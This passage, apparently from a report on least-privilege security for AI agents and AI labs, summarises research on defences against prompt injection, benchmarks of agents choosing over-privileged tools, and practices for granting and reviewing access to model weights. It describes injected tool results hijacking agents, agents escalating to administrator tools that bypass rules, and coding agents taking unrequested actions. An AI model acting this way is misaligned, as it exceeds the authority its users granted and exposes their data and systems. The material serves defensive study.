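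Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which tool results contain malicious instructions. GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without a defence and 1.0 percent with Progent. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios and five kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. They did not report how long the additional model calls took or how much they cost.

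In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 percent attack success rate therefore depends mostly on GPT-4o writing good policies, because the solver's guarantee matters only if someone can refuse an expansion. On AgentDojo, the first policy brought attack success down to 2.5 percent before any updates. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so there were few to review.

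Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of useful tools. Shi and colleagues think that even people would struggle to tell the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that used this knowledge stopped every attack.

A defence that has a model choose the necessary tools beforehand and hides the rest completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks through, because it had to allow or block each tool entirely. This supports limiting the arguments an agent can pass to a tool as well as the tools it can see.

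Newer models resist injection better even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. Attacks designed to trick the policy writer raised the success rate only slightly.

Progent does not control what an agent writes in a permitted message, and it cannot stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different legitimate hotel. They also let agents use non-sensitive reading tools on AgentDojo without restriction, so the benchmark provides weaker evidence about protecting confidential data than about preventing harmful actions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that handwritten policies are prone to errors and that malicious tool results could cause an update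 to loosen the rules. The solver turns such an update into a request for approval, which protects the user only if the approver notices the problem.

### MiniScope's minimal permissions

A Progent rule can apply to a single recipient, but many online services offer only broader permissions. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a user connect an app to an account without giving the app the password. The user grants one or more scopes, each permitting a group of operations, such as reading email or managing a calendar.

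*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) finds the narrowest scopes for an agent's plan. It first works out which scopes contain others by comparing the operations they permit, because scope names are an unreliable guide. In Google Calendar, for example, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading only events the user owns, but it permits fewer operations.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the smallest total. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers the first call and permits 10 operations, another covers the second and permits 10 different ones, and a third covers both and permits 12. The first two scopes together permit 20 operations, so the third is better. MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once:

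minimise the sum of cost(s) over the chosen scopes s, so that every planned call has at least one scope that permits it

By default, MiniScope gives each scope a penalty equal to the number of operations it permits. If the agent lacks a scope it needs, MiniScope asks the user to refuse it or allow it once, for the session or always. The agent gets a session token and never receives the user's real credentials. MiniScope adds the credentials to each call only after checking it, so the agent cannot submit a harmless plan and then use them for something else.

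For the evaluation summary, the lead would approve reading the relevant files and sending email. MiniScope would then allow the fourth call, because permission to send email usually covers every recipient. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop attacks that stay within a granted scope. MiniScope would help if the injected text asked the agent to delete emails, because the lead would see a request for a permission that the task did not need.

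The MiniScope paper compares its method with models that choose the scopes themselves, using requests that a language model invented for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the minimal set of scopes 70 to 83 percent of the time, and two open models only 20 to 34 percent. Today's models may do better, but a solver finds the minimum every time and is much cheaper. For requests involving several services, MiniScope raised the average time from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds, while having GPT-5 choose the scopes raised it to 20.5 seconds and added about 6 cents per request. The tests did not measure how often attacks succeeded.

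Zhu and colleagues also checked the connections to outside services that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised as read-only, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete emails. Those scopes permitted 50 operations, but the connection needed only 32.

Which set of permissions is "minimal" depends on what the solver counts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope uses its cost measure to choose among possible sets of permissions, without discussing whether the best answer is unique. Two sets may both be sufficient even though neither contains the other. If one allows six harmless reading operations and the other allows five operations, including deletion, choosing the smaller set means allowing deletion. A company can give dangerous operations more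 weight, but someone has to decide how much.

### AC4A's permissions on resources

An agent may be able to reach the same data through several tools, and a rule about one tool does not restrict the others. AC4A attaches permissions to the data instead. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, and access to a branch includes everything below it. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` stands for a calendar's events in June 2026. A permission pairs a resource with an action such as read, write or create.

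When an agent calls a tool, a function supplied by the application lists the permissions that the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose the evaluation software used a tree of benchmarks and runs, and the agent had permission to read `Benchmark(arithmetic)::Run(12)`. If it asked to compare runs 12 and 13, the calculation would be

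{run 12, run 13} − {run 12} = {run 13}

AC4A would refuse the call and show the user that permission for run 13 was missing. It checks permission for each action separately, so permission to read a run doesn't allow the agent to change it.

AC4A applies the same permissions to web pages. A configuration file connects parts of a page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places a dark box over any part the agent lacks permission for. An agent that may read run 12 but not change it could see the scores on a web dashboard but not the "delete" button.

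Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system with a simple game and with a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that booking, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but Sharma and Grossman did not measure how well it resists attacks, the share of tasks completed or the cost.

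The AC4A paper describes the configuration files as the biggest practical problem, because somebody has to write one for each site and update it whenever the site changes. AC4A also leaves any part of a page visible if the file does not mention it, the opposite of default deny. If a redesign moves restricted test questions to a new part of the dashboard, the agent can read them until somebody updates the file. Permissions also last until a user removes them, so an agent that received write access to change one calendar event could later delete another event on the same day.

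### Narrowing access to a task or a step

PAuth and AgenTRIM are both designed to keep permissions from outlasting the work they are for. As Surapani and colleagues describe it, PAuth breaks the user's request into parts and derives from them a narrow set of permissions, called an "authorization envelope". The envelope can limit the operations, objects, recipients, time allowed and how far the agent may delegate the job. For the evaluation summary, it might permit one email to the team within the next hour and no further delegation. If the lead had written only "tell everyone how run 12 went", PAuth would have to infer who "everyone" was. A manipulated request could also make the envelope too broad.

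Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) designed *AgenTRIM* to keep agents from having unnecessary permissions and from failing to use tools they need. Before deployment, according to Surapani and colleagues, the system reconstructs and verifies what each tool's interface does. While the agent works, it filters the available tools at every step and checks calls against the state of the task. In the example, it could offer the email tool only after the agent had read the scores. Its designers tested it against the attacks in AgentDojo.

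The published tests of Progent, MiniScope and AC4A measured different things, so they do not show which is best:

| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo and ASB | 39.9% → 1.0%; 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same as without it | 6% of AgentDojo policy updates need approval; time and money not reported |
| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten real services | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more time; users confirm 18–60% of requests |
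| AC4A | Two demonstrations | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

A company could combine them, for example by using MiniScope to request narrow scopes from outside services and Progent to restrict the recipients.

### Who writes the policy

Every design depends on someone or something knowing what a task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user of GitLab, a service for managing software projects, who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent's permissions have to change. The system can clear the agent's memory and start again, which is safe but loses useful information. Otherwise, it has to write new permissions when the agent's memory already contains text from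 strangers.

People who write policies by hand need security expertise and cannot foresee every request. Models can write policies quickly, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter might reduce the excess permissions but cause it to leave out more of the necessary ones. The agent itself is poorly suited to writing its own policy, since *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that agents often choose tools with more privilege than they need.

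A sensible compromise is to have people write a few permanent prohibitions, such as rules A and B in the example, and a model write the narrower rules for each task. Progent supports this arrangement, in which the model's mistakes cannot override the prohibitions.

### Approvals that become routine

Asking the user about anything doubtful works only if the user reads the question. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users had to confirm 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would see about four to 12 prompts. Users may approve these as automatically as Anthropic's employees seemed to approve a coding agent's commands.

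MiniScope shows users fewer permission prompts by asking them to approve groups of operations. In a simulation, a security-conscious user had to answer a quarter as many prompts as when each operation required its own. But approving a group grants broader permissions than approving a single operation, and a tired user who chooses "always allow" gives up the protection for future tasks as well.

Surapani and colleagues recommend prompting only for decisions that matter and showing what the agent is trying to do, with which data, and which earlier sources influenced it. A prompt for the fourth call could show the lead that the agent is trying to email run 12's results to an outside address after reading a contractor's note. A prompt that read only "Allow the agent to use email?" would omit those details. The lead should also be able to correct the recipient or allow the call only once.

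### Agents that operate a screen

Progent's rules do not cover agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. These agents make calls like `click(640, 410)`, which could mean "save", "send" or "delete" depending on what is at that position. A rule about mouse positions would stop working as soon as somebody resized the window.

AC4A covers forbidden parts of web pages. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, ceLLMate, which checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. Whichever button the agent presses, the browser has to send a request, such as "post this comment on issue 745", which a rule can allow or refuse. ceLLMate requires website developers to describe what their requests do, and predicting the right rules from a task written in ordinary language remains an open problem.

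### Harmless permissions that combine

Permissions that are reasonable individually can be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak the files. Agents can also reveal secrets by combining facts. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, a location history and a contact list may infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone.

Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss risks that arise when agents work together. Suppose one agent can only read the benchmark answers and write to a shared notes folder, and another can only read the notes and email customers. Neither can leak the answers alone, but if the first writes an answer in the notes, the second can email it to a customer.

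Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such paths before deploying the agents. In this method, a company draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if they can communicate directly. Direct communication counts in both directions, because even a helper's reply might contain an injected instruction. For each pair, the method then measures how far apart the resources they can use are in the company's structure:

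distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at 0, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If F is 1, two resources in different departments have a distance of 1/2, while two in the same team three levels down have a distance of 1/128. The company keeps only arrows whose greatest distance reaches its chosen threshold. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the remaining arrows.

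In the example, this would show a connection between the agent that reads the answers and the agent that emails customers, so a reviewer could separate their folders or remove one of the permissions. The method is deliberately cautious and will also flag many paths that no agent would ever use. Parisel illustrates it with an invented company and has not tested it on real incidents.

Another defence is to track information as the agent uses it. If a note contains anything from the benchmark answers, the system labels it, and an agent that has read the note can no longer email people outside the company. Surapani and colleagues discuss several methods of this kind but list limits on combined information among the main unsolved problems. Strict labels can make agents less useful. Once the customer agent has read one labelled note, it cannot send even an unrelated reply to a customer until it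 starts again without the note or a person approves the message.

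## Whether AI agents choose the least privilege they need

A policy on tool calls often allows an agent to do a task in more than one way. Suppose the evaluation lead's agent can get run 12's scores from a read-only tool or from the administration console, which can also rewrite every access control list. Choosing the console would be an over-privileged choice, meaning that the agent uses a more powerful tool than the task requires. Every check would pass because the agent has permission to use both tools, but a mistake or a prompt injection can do far more damage through the console.

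### A test with 544 scenarios

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often agents choose the least privilege they need. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each task comes with three standard tools and three high-privilege ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools can complete the task alone.

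In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tries a standard enrolment tool, which returns an error and a request to try again. The agent instead calls an administrator tool that bypasses all the enrolment rules, without retrying the first tool or trying the other two standard ones.

By design, the first call to each standard tool fails for a temporary reason unrelated to permissions, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The high-privilege tools always work. The agent has five turns, and its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones.

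Among the 11 models tested, Qwen3-8B made such choices in 64.9 percent of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Failures made escalation much more likely. For example, GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Most models were also more willing to take administrator rights or skip a safety check than to use a tool that affected people or systems beyond the user's request.

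### What "6 of 11" means

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 6 of 11 agents chose over-privileged tools in more than 30 percent of cases across 544 scenarios. The six are Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2.

The 30 percent figure comes from a test in which every standard tool fails at first, so it does not show how often these agents over-reach in ordinary tasks. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October. They also tested three small models without the initial failures. One of them, Qwen3-8B, used a high-privilege tool in 8.1 percent of tasks without the failures and 70.4 percent with them.

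The measure also misses many unnecessary escalations. If an agent tries each standard tool once, gets three errors and then uses an administrator tool, the benchmark does not count this as over-privileged, although retrying any standard tool would have worked. In the October runs, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0 percent on this measure but used a high-privilege tool in 87.3 percent of tasks.

The list of six is not stable either. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 55.9 percent in June to 12.9 percent in October, and DeepSeek-v3.2's fell from 31.8 to 18.6 percent. Parkinson and colleagues note that the two studies differed in tool order and in how they ran the models.

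### Instructions and further training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably teach it to choose weaker tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. One model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent.

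They then tried telling agents to prefer the tools with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same permission level before escalating. This helped, but less after standard tools had failed.

Training models specifically to restrain their tool use worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on about 2,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning. The basic reward was 1 for completing a task with standard tools alone and −1 for using a high-privilege tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, and the three trained models each kept at least 95.8 percent of their scores on general tests.

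These gains may overstate what the models learned about privilege. The practice tools failed on the first call and worked on the second, as in the benchmark, so the models may have partly learned that a second call works.

### Showing agents each tool's privilege

Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, adding a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. They ran each model under five conditions: no help, the labels, Yang and colleagues' instruction, both together, and irrelevant labels giving each tool's typical response time. The software did not enforce the labels.

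In each cell below, the first figure is the share of tasks in which the agent escalated before trying every standard tool. The second is the share it completed without any high-privilege tool.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63% / 12% | 48% / 14% | 21% / 24% | 7% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% / 19% | 19% / 22% | 10% / 40% | 3% / 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% / 6% | 6% / 14% | 4% / 20% | 2% / 31% |
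| GPT-5.2 | 6% / 51% | 2% / 52% | 2% / 69% | 0% / 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 12% | 1% / 15% | 1% / 30% | 1% / 20% |

The labels reduced early escalation by 3 to 19 percentage points on every model except Claude, which had little room to improve. The response-time labels produced no such benefit, so added text alone does not explain the improvement. On two small models, most of the effect remained when 30 percent of the labels had random values. But an agent that relies on labels can also follow a false one, so the labels need to come from a source that outsiders cannot edit.

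For most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to high-privilege tools. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without labels, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools before using the same high-privilege tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, and the retry succeeded.

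Claude's completion rate was low because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counts as an incomplete task in the test, but a company might prefer it to an unauthorised shortcut. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's early escalation from 12.9 to 3.9 percent, but its completion rate also fell, from 82.0 to 45.2 percent, partly because it more often called tools that did not exist.

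### Making privilege a cost in the plan

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, which Parkinson wrote with two of the same colleagues, proposes charging agents for extra access. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more within limits its owner has set. Each borrowed permission uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The agent sees the price before it chooses a tool and can return a permission early to save budget. The cost per minute is

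cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w measures how powerful each borrowed permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The surcharge h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s depends on how many of three things the agent has: text from strangers, private data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. It is 1.5 with one and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

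Suppose an agent that reads public bug reports has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the repository adds a second risky element, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 units for 20 minutes. A more careful agent reads for six minutes, using 9 units, before it asks to write. The second request raises the combined rate slightly, to 14 units a minute. The agent keeps both permissions for six minutes, using 84 units, and then returns them, for a total of 93 units.

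These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the full design. The label experiment supports the idea that agents respond to risk when they can see it, but it did not include a budget. The budget and the forbidden combinations work without the agent's cooperation, provided that all its access goes through the system and the risk labels are correct. However, a hijacked agent could use up the budget and stop legitimate work, and moving private code to a public repository would need special approval.

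### Working out permissions in advance

If agents could predict the permissions a task needs, software could grant only those. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 120 command-line tasks. Each model saw the task and the files, then wrote a policy stating which files the agent could read, write or run. Programs checked whether the task still worked under that policy and whether attacks succeeded.

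Leading models often wrote policies that were too narrow in some places and too broad in others. More reasoning time made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, so some wrote policies that exposed too much and others wrote ones too narrow for the task to work.

Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task to find all the permissions it might need, then review each one and remove those it could not justify. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 percent for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

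### Vague requests and newer models

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without telling them to prefer low privilege. Each model first had to choose a "skill", a written guide to one kind of job, from a list of 20. Each chose a skill with too much privilege, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5 to 52.7 percent of cases. The failure rate was 3 to 17 percent when the request made clear what authority was needed, but 75 to 87 percent when the wording suggested a broader job than the user needed.

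In a second test, the models received a skill with its limits spelled out and had to select tools for a request. They failed in 45.2 to 66.6 percent of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice. The scoring is strict, however, because it counts any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even a harmless one. The models also only named tools and did not use them.

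GPT-5.2 did well on ToolPrivBench, while GPT-5.5 failed more than half of each FORTIS test. ToolPrivBench and FORTIS are too different to show whether newer models have become less restrained. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on both FORTIS tests, so larger models were not always better. These results are a poor guide to how newer, stronger models behave, such as Claude Fable 5.

### When no choice is clearly the smallest

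ToolPrivBench's reviewers removed scenarios where it was unclear which tools had more privilege, but real services contain many such cases. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For about 30 percent of the Microsoft Graph tasks it constructed and 3.2 percent of the Google tasks, no single set of permissions was the smallest.

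An agent can read details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which can change something, while the other allows 565, 61 of which can. The safer choice depends on whether the company cares more about limiting the total number of operations or the damage an agent could do.

The paper also tested whether six leading models could choose the permissions that granted the least extra authority. They picked a minimal set in 99.0 percent of cases, but the set with the fewest operations in only 74.1 percent. In 22.1 percent, another set was at least as good on all four of the paper's risk measures and better on at least one. A company that cares about these differences has to tell the agent which risks matter most, or show the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

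### Whether restraint carries over to unfamiliar tools

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks that used a command line and connected services. They scored each action on six kinds of authority, such as changing data, reading secrets or affecting many files. They lowered the reward if the agent tried to use more authority than the task required, even if the software blocked the attempt.

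After training, the model safely completed 98.5 percent of 500 new tasks in the same environment, up from 64.4 percent. It did equally well on kinds of task it had never seen in training. But on ToolPrivBench, its rate of over-privileged choices barely changed, from 45.2 to 45.0 percent. With a least-privilege instruction added, the rate was 37.9 percent for the trained model and 41.2 percent for the untrained one.

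Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them designed to resemble ToolPrivBench. Its rate fell to 38.1 percent, or 26.7 percent with the instruction. This shows that more training can reduce a known weakness, but not that the improvement will carry over to tools unlike those used in training.

The tests also leave out most of the consequences of a real failure. A simulated tool recovers on the second call, so an agent that retries loses only one turn. A real outage may last hours, and using an administrator tool may then be justified if a person approves it. Agents in these tests cannot cause real damage by choosing the wrong tool, so the results measure how often they escalate but not how much harm escalation would cause.

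### Restraint and enforced limits

The strongest argument for enforced limits is that a company can withhold tools an agent does not need. The enrolment agent could not have misused administrator tools if it had not been given them. Training an agent to show restraint cannot guarantee this, which is why Li and colleagues also want limits enforced outside the model.

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks in which the standard tools fail at first and it has an administrator tool it doesn't need. At the rates Parkinson and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-397B, it would use a high-privilege tool in about 77 tasks without labels or the instruction, and in 39 with both. If the company removed the unnecessary tools from 90 of the tasks, those numbers would fall to about 8 and 4. Removing the tools prevents more high-privilege use than labels and the instruction do, but adding both still halves the remaining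 cases.

Those remaining cases are hard to eliminate because neither people nor models can always predict what a task will need. Strict limits can also interfere with useful work. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions on network access, files and administrator rights, and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

An agent can also misuse permissions it needs. A coding agent that is allowed to delete temporary files can delete more than its user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list everything that is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the rest. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites tests in which the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranged from 0 to 17.1 percent depending only on the wording of the prompt. A fixed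 list of permissions may not stop such actions, because the agent may need the same permissions for its actual task.

Software that judges each action in context can catch some overeager actions, but it misses others. According to Tu and Tu, Anthropic's automatic approval system for Claude Code missed 17 percent of 52 overeager actions in the company's own test, and outside testers found a miss rate as high as 81 percent.

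A company should therefore set enforced limits first. Labels and a least-privilege instruction take little effort to add for the tools those limits leave available. Further training makes the most sense for an agent that uses the same tools every day, where the company can test whether the agent still limits itself to the privilege it needs, and test again whenever it adds a tool.

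## Granting, reviewing and withdrawing access

A permission that was right when somebody granted it can become wrong as people change jobs, programs are retired and agents get new tools. To keep an access control list correct, a company has to end each grant on time, regularly look for permissions that nobody needs, and regularly check that its systems deny the requests they should.

### One grant from request to withdrawal

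Suppose the small AI company's inference server starts crashing when it loads the final weights, and an engineer suspects that the file is damaged. The engineer has no access to the weights and sends this request:

```
subject     engineer-14
object      final weights, copy on inference server 3
operation   read
purpose     find out why the server crashes on loading (ticket 2291)
start       Tuesday 10:00
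end         Tuesday 13:00
```

The production lead, whom the register lists as the owner of the weights, decides whether to grant the request. A stated purpose lets the lead look for a safer way to do the job. Here, a program could compute the file's hash and compare it with the recorded one. If the two match, the file is intact and the engineer doesn't need to read it. If they differ and the engineer has to find out which part is damaged, the lead approves the request, along with the second approver that access to weights should require. The stated purpose also helps when someone checks the log afterwards. A ticket for checking one file would not explain why the engineer had read all four copies of the weights.

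At 13:00 the system removes the entry automatically, so nobody has to remember to do it. It must also close any session still open. Expiry does not affect any copy the engineer has already made.

If three hours are not enough, the engineer should send a new request that explains what work remains. One-click renewal can turn a temporary grant into a permanent one. An engineer who needs the same access every week probably needs a better tool, such as one that checks the file automatically, or a narrow permanent permission.

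People often keep their old permissions after changing jobs. When an engineer moves to the evaluation team, someone will quickly add the new permissions, because the engineer can't work without them. Nobody complains about the old ones, so they stay in place, and after three moves the engineer may have the access of four jobs. To prevent this, a company can end all of a person's grants on the date of the move and let the old team request a short extension for the handover.

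After disabling the login of someone who leaves the company, an administrator also has to end the person's open sessions, cancel any keys and tokens they created, change shared passwords they knew, and find new owners for their service accounts.

It is safer to disable a retired program's service account for a month before deleting it, in case another program still depends on the account. The administrator should then delete the permissions attached to the account's name, so that no later account inherits them.

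### Emergency access

If the inference server fails at 3 a.m. and the production lead is asleep, waiting for approval may do more harm than the access control prevents. Many companies therefore keep an emergency account that gives an engineer on duty broad permissions without prior approval. It is often called a "break-glass" account, after the cover on a fire alarm.

An emergency account can also be used to bypass every other control, like the "force submit" command that RAND warned about. The company can reduce the danger by limiting who can open the account, ending each use after perhaps an hour, and immediately alerting several people when it is opened, so that they know if an attacker gets in. The log should go to a system that the emergency account cannot change.

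Someone who did not use the emergency account should review each use, ideally on the next working day. The reviewer should compare the log with the reported emergency and check whether the engineer opened anything the repair did not require, or left behind new accounts, changed access lists or copied files. The reviewer should then have those changes undone and the emergency account's credentials replaced. If the company skips the review, everyone who can open the account effectively has permanent access.

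In some emergencies even a short delay is too long, but others turn out to be routine. If engineers open an emergency account twice a month to restart the same program, they need an ordinary permission to restart it.

### How much temporary access reduces exposure

Suppose 40 people have permanent access to an asset. A week has 168 hours, so together they hold

40 × 168 = 6,720 person-hours of access a week

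If 40 people each need access for only three hours a week, replacing permanent permissions with temporary grants reduces the total from 6,720 person-hours a week to 120, a cut of 98 percent. Much of this cut comes from removing access outside working hours. Limiting the permanent permissions to a 40-hour working week would already reduce the total to 1,600.

The saving matters most against a thief who has to use a stolen password at once. At a random moment, any one account has a 3 in 168 chance of having access, or 1.8 percent. But an intruder who controls all 40 accounts does much better. If the grants fall at random times, the chance that at least one is active is

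1 − (1 − 3/168)⁴⁰ ≈ 51%

An intruder can wait, because every account will have access at some point in the week. The intruder can also request access in the employee's name, and the protection then depends on how carefully the owner reads the request.

Person-hours also don't measure how much someone can do in an hour. Copying a 1 TB file in three hours takes an average speed of 93 MB a second, which a data centre's network can easily provide. A dishonest employee with a legitimate three-hour grant may therefore have enough time to steal the file. The 98 percent cut in exposure may hardly change the risk from such an employee unless the company also limits output.

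### The permission gap

Temporary grants work for occasional tasks, but people and programs also need some permanent permissions. To find out which of these are unnecessary, a company can measure the permission gap, the share of granted permissions that a subject has not used over a stated period:

gap = (granted − used) / granted

If a service account has 120 permissions and used 18 of them in the last 90 days, its gap, the share of permissions it did not use, is (120 − 18) / 120 = 85 percent.

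The 102 unused permissions are candidates for removal, but some may be rare and necessary. Suppose the account restores a backup about once every two years, at unpredictable times. The chance that it has not done so in a given 90-day period is

e^(−90/730) ≈ 88%

A company that removed every permission left unused for 90 days would almost certainly remove this one and discover the mistake during an outage. Even over two years, the permission would go unused 37 percent of the time. Permissions for jobs with a fixed date, such as preparing a yearly audit, cause the same problem.

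The asset's owner should therefore review the unused permissions before anyone removes them. In this example, the owner might find that 95 of the 102 came from a copied role or an old project, and that the other seven are for rare tasks. Those seven could become temporary or emergency grants. If the program must keep them, it will have 25 permissions and regularly use 18, leaving a gap of 28 percent even though it needs all 25. A practice restore every few months would test both the backup and the permission to restore it.

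Another weakness of the measure is that it counts permission to read a public file the same as permission to delete the final weights. Its result can also change with the counting method, because a wildcard might count as one permission or several hundred.

A used permission may still be unnecessary. Each time an AI agent uses an administrator tool it could have done without, as many did in Yang and colleagues' tests, the log makes that permission look needed, and the gap between granted and used permissions shrinks. For agents, it is better to compare granted permissions with what the task requires. By that measure, the ChatGPT Gmail connection that Zhu and colleagues examined had a gap of 36 percent, since 18 of its 50 operations were unneeded.

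### Reviews that find something

In an access review, an asset's owner confirms or removes each entry on its access control list. If 40 people have 120 permissions each, the owner has 4,800 entries to check. Even at ten seconds each, that takes more than 13 hours, and few people will read the last thousand carefully.

Reviewers pay more attention to a shorter list, so software can select the entries most likely to be wrong, such as permissions unused since the last review, permissions that nobody else on the person's team has, and accounts with no current owner in the register. The company also has to decide what happens when an owner doesn't respond to a review. Removing access is usually right for a person, who can ask for it again, but removing the inference server's access could shut down the product.

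Some failures do not show up in the list at all and have to be found through other signs:

| Failure | Sign that reveals it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | It logs in from two cities at once, or works around the clock | Give each person an account and change the password |
| Orphaned service account | Its owner has left, or its program has retired | Disable it and see what stops working |
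| Copy outside the register | A file with the same hash appears on an unlisted server | Delete it or register it, then find out who made it |
| Access kept from an old job | One team member has permissions that no colleague has | Ask the asset's owner, then remove them |
| Temporary grant that never ends | Ten renewals in a row with the same reason | Find out what the regular need is |
| Routine use of the emergency account | The same repair appears every few weeks | Create a narrow permission for it |
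| Careless approval | An approver accepts every request within seconds | Send a test request that the approver should refuse |
| Borrowed badge or login | An employee's badge opens a door while the employee is abroad | Suspend access and check earlier activity |

None of these signs is conclusive. An account that is active all night may belong to a training job, and a changed or re-compressed copy of a file will have a different hash. Copies of weights are easier to find by size, since few other files are that large.

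### Requests that should fail

Reviews compare the rules with what people need. A company also has to test whether the system enforces the rules, and it can't wait for complaints, because people rarely report having too much access.

A negative test sends a request that the system should refuse. For the engineer's temporary grant, the security team could use test accounts and a harmless file with the same permissions as the weights:

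| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read server 3's copy at 12:00 | Allowed |
| Overwrite that copy at 12:00 | Refused |
| Read server 4's copy at 12:00 | Refused |
| Read server 3's copy at 13:01 | Refused |
| Continue at 13:01 in a session opened at 12:55 | Refused |
| Read server 3's copy at 12:00 from a contractor's account | Refused |

The first request should succeed, which shows that the test account works. If the account's password has expired, all five forbidden requests will fail and the test will seem to pass. Each refusal is convincing only if a nearly identical request succeeds. The team should also confirm that every refusal appears in the log.

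The tests need to run again after each change, including changes to internal tools. According to The Indian Express, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of such tools, including the isolated environments where researchers tested new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work and did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

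Direct requests won't reveal somebody who can reach the weights through another account. To find these indirect routes, the team can work backwards from the weights:

1. List every subject that may read them.
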